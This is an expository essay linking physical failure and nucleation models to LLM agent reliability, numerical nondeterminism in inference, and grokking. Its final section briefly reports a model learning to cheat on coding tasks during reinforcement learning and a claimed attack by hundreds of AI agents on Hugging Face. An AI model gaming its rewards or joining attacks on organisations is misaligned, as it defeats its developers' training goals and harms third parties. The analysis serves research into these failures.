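An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. If a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability p^N, as in Weibull's chain with steps in place of links. At p = 0.99, this probability is 0.37 for 100 steps, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it falls below one half at 69 steps.

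Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, as some solids can stop a crack. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent that has a 3 per cent chance of making an error at each step, where each uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance per step of becoming a final failure. Over 100 steps, an agent that never repairs its errors avoids final failure 11 per cent of the time. If it has a 50 per cent chance per step of repairing an existing error, that rises to 77 per cent.

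Even with recovery, longer tasks are still more likely to fail. The repairing agent fails at a steady rate of about 0.26 per cent per step, so only 7 per cent of its runs would survive 1,000 steps. Its task is still a chain, but each link is a longer stretch of work, much as a block of fuses can act as a link when a single fuse cannot.

Measured recovery rates vary widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an early coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time overall but 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of multi-step tasks. The model made errors in 79 per cent of runs on one set and 96 per cent on the other, and later corrected only 19 per cent of the faulty steps. Larger models may well do better.

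The steps are not independent either. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), later steps treat the output of earlier ones as correct even when it isn't, as with a table made without a necessary filter. The result can be consistent but wrong. An early error that shows up only later resembles the crack in the Flight 232 disc, which began in the first few flights.

Dependence between errors can also make long tasks more likely to succeed than p^N implies. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law, and finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. Suppose that one run in ten derails at the start and the others never fail. Then 90 per cent of runs succeed at any length. A tester who saw 90 per cent success at 100 steps and assumed independent errors would predict about 35 per cent at 1,000 steps.

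*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds recovery into the system around the agent. The system periodically saves the state of the agent and its working environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates over the alternatives tested. It works only for steps that the system can undo, which excludes actions such as sending money or deleting someone else's data. For a task made up of irreversible steps, p^N is the better estimate.

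## Chaotic sensitivity and nucleation in networks

The smallest errors in a network come from its arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each operation, so the order of operations matters. In a typical programming language, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. A language model performs billions of such operations for every token. If rounding errors grew as small disturbances do in the weather, a difference in the last digit could change a whole answer.

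### Rounding errors in one pass

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested this on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They shifted the numbers that represent a prompt by a tiny amount and measured how far the activations of the last layer moved. The result depended on the size of the shift:

- In the constant regime, rounding erases the shift, and the output stays the same to the last bit. For one prompt in Llama, this held for shifts up to about 10⁻¹⁰.
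- In the chaotic regime, the shift survives the first rounding and causes further rounding differences in later layers. The output then changes by a similar amount whatever the direction of the shift.
- In the signal-dominated regime, with shifts of around 0.1, rounding hardly matters, and the output moves more in the directions to which the network is more sensitive.

The instability was measured by moving the input along a line in tiny steps and dividing each change in the output by the step length. The median of these slopes was zero for both models, but the mean lay between 260,000 and 8.8 million.

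Means this large come more from dividing by a tiny step than from any large change in the output. Suppose rounding moves the output by 0.0001 at one step in ten, and each step is 10⁻¹⁰ long. The slope is then a million at those steps and zero at the others, so the median is zero and the mean is 100,000. If the step were 0.1 long, the same movement would give a slope of 0.001. In the experiment, the largest movement over a whole series of steps was between 0.0001 and 0.015. The top token's score exceeded the second's by 0.5 to 1.0 on average, and in three of the four combinations of model and prompt set this lead stayed the same to four decimal places.

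The difference between the two outputs stopped growing at the size of the rounding noise, and averaging removed it. In a chaotic system, it would have kept growing until the outputs were as unlike as those for two unrelated prompts. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a single measurement in one sensitive direction gave a slope above 900. Averaging over 100 slightly shifted copies of the input brought it to about 600, close to the 615 that Islam and colleagues calculated for the network without rounding errors. Apart from the rounding noise, then, the network responds smoothly and with limited sensitivity.

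The noise can still decide the next token when two candidates are almost tied. Islam and colleagues altered the same prompt's numbers until they produced such a near-tie, then recorded the winning token on a grid of points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Between 15 and 16 per cent of neighbouring points had different winners, compared with the 50 per cent expected if a coin toss had decided each point. Because they constructed the near-tie, the experiment does not show how often near-ties occur in ordinary text.

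### The loop of generated tokens

A single pass through a network has no true Lyapunov exponent, because the exponent is an average over unlimited time and a network has a finite number of layers, such as the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. When a model generates text, however, it adds each token it picks and runs again on the longer text, with no fixed end.

In this loop small differences usually disappear. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, two runs with slightly different scores still pick the same token unless the top two are nearly tied. At a near tie, they may pick different words and continue from different texts. Divergence therefore involves a wait for a rare event and then a jump, which is more like the freezing of a droplet than the steady growth of errors in Lorenz's model. If the two runs pick different tokens at an average of one position in 1,000,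 about 10 per cent of pairs diverge within 100 tokens and 63 per cent within 1,000.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), for example, reports giving a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By the end there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8 per cent chance of matching.

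Thinking Machines Lab traced the divergence to batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, which varied and changed the order of additions. A common explanation is that the processor's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of additions, but the lab found that the same set of requests always gave the same result. After the team rewrote the operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the same kind of intervention as switching off the thermal noise in the turbulence model, and it shows that rounding caused the divergence. The rewrite also slowed the system, lengthening one test from 26 seconds to 42.

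Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also varied the hardware. They ran models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at zero temperature on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit format, BF16, one reasoning model's answers diverged on more than 90 per cent of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers they diverged on 2.2 per cent, and usually later in the text.

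The 32-bit format has 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If the winner changed in proportion to the rounding error, changes would be rarer by the same factor. A 90 per cent chance of divergence corresponds to an average of 2.3 changes per answer, and a 2.2 per cent chance to 0.022, which is only about 100 times fewer. The true ratio could be higher, since the 90 per cent is a lower limit, but the number of changes is evidently not simply proportional to the rounding error.

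*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) gives more evidence that near-ties matter. Switching between two 16-bit formats on identical hardware changed the text for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts. Du and Khan then repeated the last step of the calculation in 32 bits, but only when the top two tokens were nearly tied. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points and barely changed the running time. The benefit vanished at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

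These experiments show that a tiny numerical difference can change a long text, but they do not demonstrate chaos in the strict sense. That would require defining a distance between two texts and showing that it grows exponentially along typical answers. Yuan and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab recorded where texts first differ, which is not enough to calculate a Lyapunov exponent.

### Wording and correctness

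Climate can be predicted even though weather can't be predicted more than two weeks ahead. The analogous question for a language model is whether runs that diverge still reach equally good answers. Both birthplaces in the Feynman texts are acceptable, since Queens is part of New York City, so at least the first difference between the texts was one of wording.

On hard problems the differences also affect correctness. Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model's score on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, varied over the 12 hardware settings. For the reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, which is about what it would be if a coin toss decided each problem. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

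On the 500 easier problems, the same model's score varied by only 1 point. If the problems vary independently, two settings would disagree on 11 per cent of them, with one right and the other wrong. Most of the divergent texts therefore probably ended with the same verdict. But a score can hide many disagreements, because an answer that becomes wrong on one problem can offset one that becomes right on another.

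Averages over many answers are more predictable than individual answers, just as climate is more predictable than weather. When the reasoning model picked its tokens partly at random and attempted each AIME problem 64 times, its average score in BF16 varied by 0.4 points between settings, compared with 1.7 points at 16 attempts. With 64 attempts, the 32-bit format did no better than BF16, so the remaining variation probably came from random sampling rather than rounding.

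A single run at zero temperature is a less reliable measure, although testers often use one because they expect it to be reproducible. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between such runs. Islam and colleagues blame rounding for the failure of 23 to 31 per cent of tasks in systems of several cooperating models. But they took those failure rates from other studies and did not test such a system themselves, so other causes are at least as likely.

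Rounding can also disturb training, which is another loop. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The program that generated the answers and the program that updated the weights rounded differently, and the reward collapsed partway through training. It did not collapse when the team corrected statistically for the mismatch or made the two programs agree to the last bit.

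### Sudden generalisation as a phase transition

Training can also produce abrupt changes without any visible disturbance. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new examples for a long time, then improves quickly. Researchers have studied it mostly in small networks that learn tasks such as modular addition. A supercooled droplet also shows no change for a long time and then freezes suddenly, which raises the question of whether grokking is a first-order transition, the kind with a nucleation barrier.

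Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, developed an early theory of this kind. They considered networks trained with random noise until the distribution of their weights stopped changing. For each neuron they calculated one number, the overlap between its weights and the feature the network had to learn.

With few training examples, the neurons' overlaps cluster around zero. Past a threshold, some are close to the maximum while others stay near zero, much as water and steam coexist. The quantity that must cross the threshold grows as the square of the number of examples.

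Rubin and colleagues compare the converted neurons to droplets, but note that the spatial meaning of the word does not apply. An ice crystal has a critical size because its surface adds free energy, whereas a group of converted neurons has no surface. The theory also describes equilibrium, so, like the free energies of water and ice, it predicts which state should be reached but not how long that takes.

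In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied how long a network stays in a metastable state before escaping. They used a linear network with only 170 weights so that they could calculate its stable states and the barriers between them. From a random start, the network learned the task's two features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. When they started it in a state that captured only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then suddenly learned the other. From a state with neither feature, it needed more than 10,000 epochs.

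Training on random batches of examples makes the weights jitter, and Ersoy and Wiesner treat this jitter as a temperature proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step) divided by the batch size. The escape times closely fitted the Arrhenius law, in which the logarithm of the mean wait is proportional to one over the temperature. But Ersoy and Wiesner varied only the learning rate, and lowering it also slows down training that has no barrier to cross, so varying the batch size too would have been a stronger test. They also started the network in the trap, and the same network did not get trapped from a random start. The experiment shows that a barrier can cause a delay like grokking, but it doesn't show that one causes the delay in ordinary training.

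Other researchers found no barrier. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues see grokking as a slow relaxation, like that of a glass. They found that the number of states available to the network does not collapse between memorizing and generalizing, and that the training error falls steadily over the same period. Nucleation would be expected to show a bottleneck, because few arrangements of the molecules contain a critical nucleus. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) cites further work that describes grokking as a geometric transition or a choice between basins. "Phase transition" may therefore refer to several different mechanisms in this literature.

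### Waiting times and critical size

The two signatures of nucleation are exponentially distributed waiting times and a critical size. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) tested for the first on parity tasks, in which a network must report whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Parity is hard to learn because knowing all but one of the bits gives no clue to the answer. If training worked by random search, waiting times would be exponential, so success would be most likely at the very start and some runs would succeed early, but none did. The learning time depended mostly on the random starting weights. The network had been making gradual progress that did not show in its accuracy.

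In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), the independent researcher Dong found both patterns by training small networks on a task that requires combining several earlier tokens, with 60 random seeds for each level of difficulty. On easy versions, the learning time varied by only 7 per cent. As the task became harder, the distribution of learning times approached the exponential, and the fitted shape parameter, which is 1 for an exponential, fell from about 220 to between 1.2 and 1.3. Dong attributes the exponential waits to the random choice of training examples, which matters more when batches are small. This could explain why the parity networks of 2022 behaved differently.

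Dong also found that the networks had solved the harder versions with a shortcut that needs only two parts, and withdrew the conclusions about the number of parts that relied on those versions. The measured waiting times are still valid, but they are for a simpler solution than the task was meant to require.

The evidence for a critical size is weaker. In a parity task without shortcuts, Dong first taught networks some parts of a solution and then measured how long they took to learn the rest. Networks that lacked three parts needed a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps when the complete solution had three, four and five parts. The wait depended on the number of missing parts, not the total number, although the uncertainty of each median was large. In Dong's account, the missing parts have to appear together, and having all but one of them does not help. Learning them is therefore a rare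 coincidence that involves no critical nucleus, whereas an ice crystal can approach its critical size one molecule at a time.

Dong found that a language model with 70 million weights learned to continue repeated sequences only if enough of its training text consisted of repeated passages. The threshold was sharp, with the model learning this in none of 12 runs with a share of 26 per cent or less, but in four of five runs with 28 per cent. Larger batches did not help below the threshold. In the small networks, a finished solution survived continued training in all eight runs if 2 per cent of the data still required it, in two runs at 0.1 per cent and in none at zero. A share below the threshold is like a temperature above the melting point, where crystals of any size melt. To find a critical size, one would keep the data mix fixed above the threshold, start with solutions complete to different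 degrees, and see which grow.

Studies also disagree about whether any training setting acts like a temperature. Dong tested the usual ones, including learning rate and batch size, and found that none did, because the noise of training depends on the state of the network and is much stronger in some directions than in others. A higher learning rate made training faster without helping it over the barrier. This conflicts with Ersoy and Wiesner's interpretation, though their tiny linear network may behave differently. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also tested an Arrhenius-type law for the time to grok. The observed times fell into three clusters, which, according to the paper, may come partly from its method of detecting the transition.

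Real language models look even less like supercooled water. In Dong's measurements on public models, the ability to continue repeated sequences appeared at about 1.24 times the training step at which a simpler component had appeared. This ratio predicted the timing in six further models with a median error of 5 per cent. If the extra wait were exponentially distributed, the typical error would be about 12 per cent, but six models are too few to exclude such a distribution. Dong estimates that each additional part lengthens the wait by only about a quarter. This corresponds to a barrier of 0.23, compared with 53 in the same units for a freezing water droplet, and a barrier this low would cause very little delay.

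### Exploits and groups of agents

Reinforcement learning can also reward an exploit, a way to score well without doing the task. Suppose a model tries an exploit once in a million attempts, and each round of training contains 10,000 attempts. The exploit first appears after 100 rounds on average. The waiting time is exponentially distributed, as it is for radioactive decay, so an exponential distribution of waiting times is not enough to show nucleation.

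In the simplest model of how an exploit spreads after its first success, the exploit earns a reward in a share p of the attempts, and each reward raises p by an amount proportional to p, so p grows at a rate proportional to p². If nothing opposes this growth, every exploit that the network samples eventually spreads. But if the rest of the training erodes the exploit at a rate proportional to p, the exploit spreads only when p exceeds a critical value, for the same reason that a Griffith crack spreads only beyond a certain length. For example, if p gains p² and loses 0.001p per round, exploits rarer than one attempt in 1,000 die out and more common ones take over. Training from several starting values of p would test whether such a threshold exists.

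In an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through training documents or prompts. The model then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, which amplified the behavior. Because the researchers had supplied the exploits, the experiment cannot show how long a model would take to find one by itself.

A behaviour could also spread past a threshold among agents that exchange messages, if each agent that adopts it persuades more than one other on average. The evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That total is not evidence of a threshold, because about as many would have joined if each agent had decided independently with a 58 per cent chance of joining. Showing a threshold would require knowing when each agent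 joined and which messages it had received by then. Showing a critical size would also require other cases in which a smaller group formed and then broke up.
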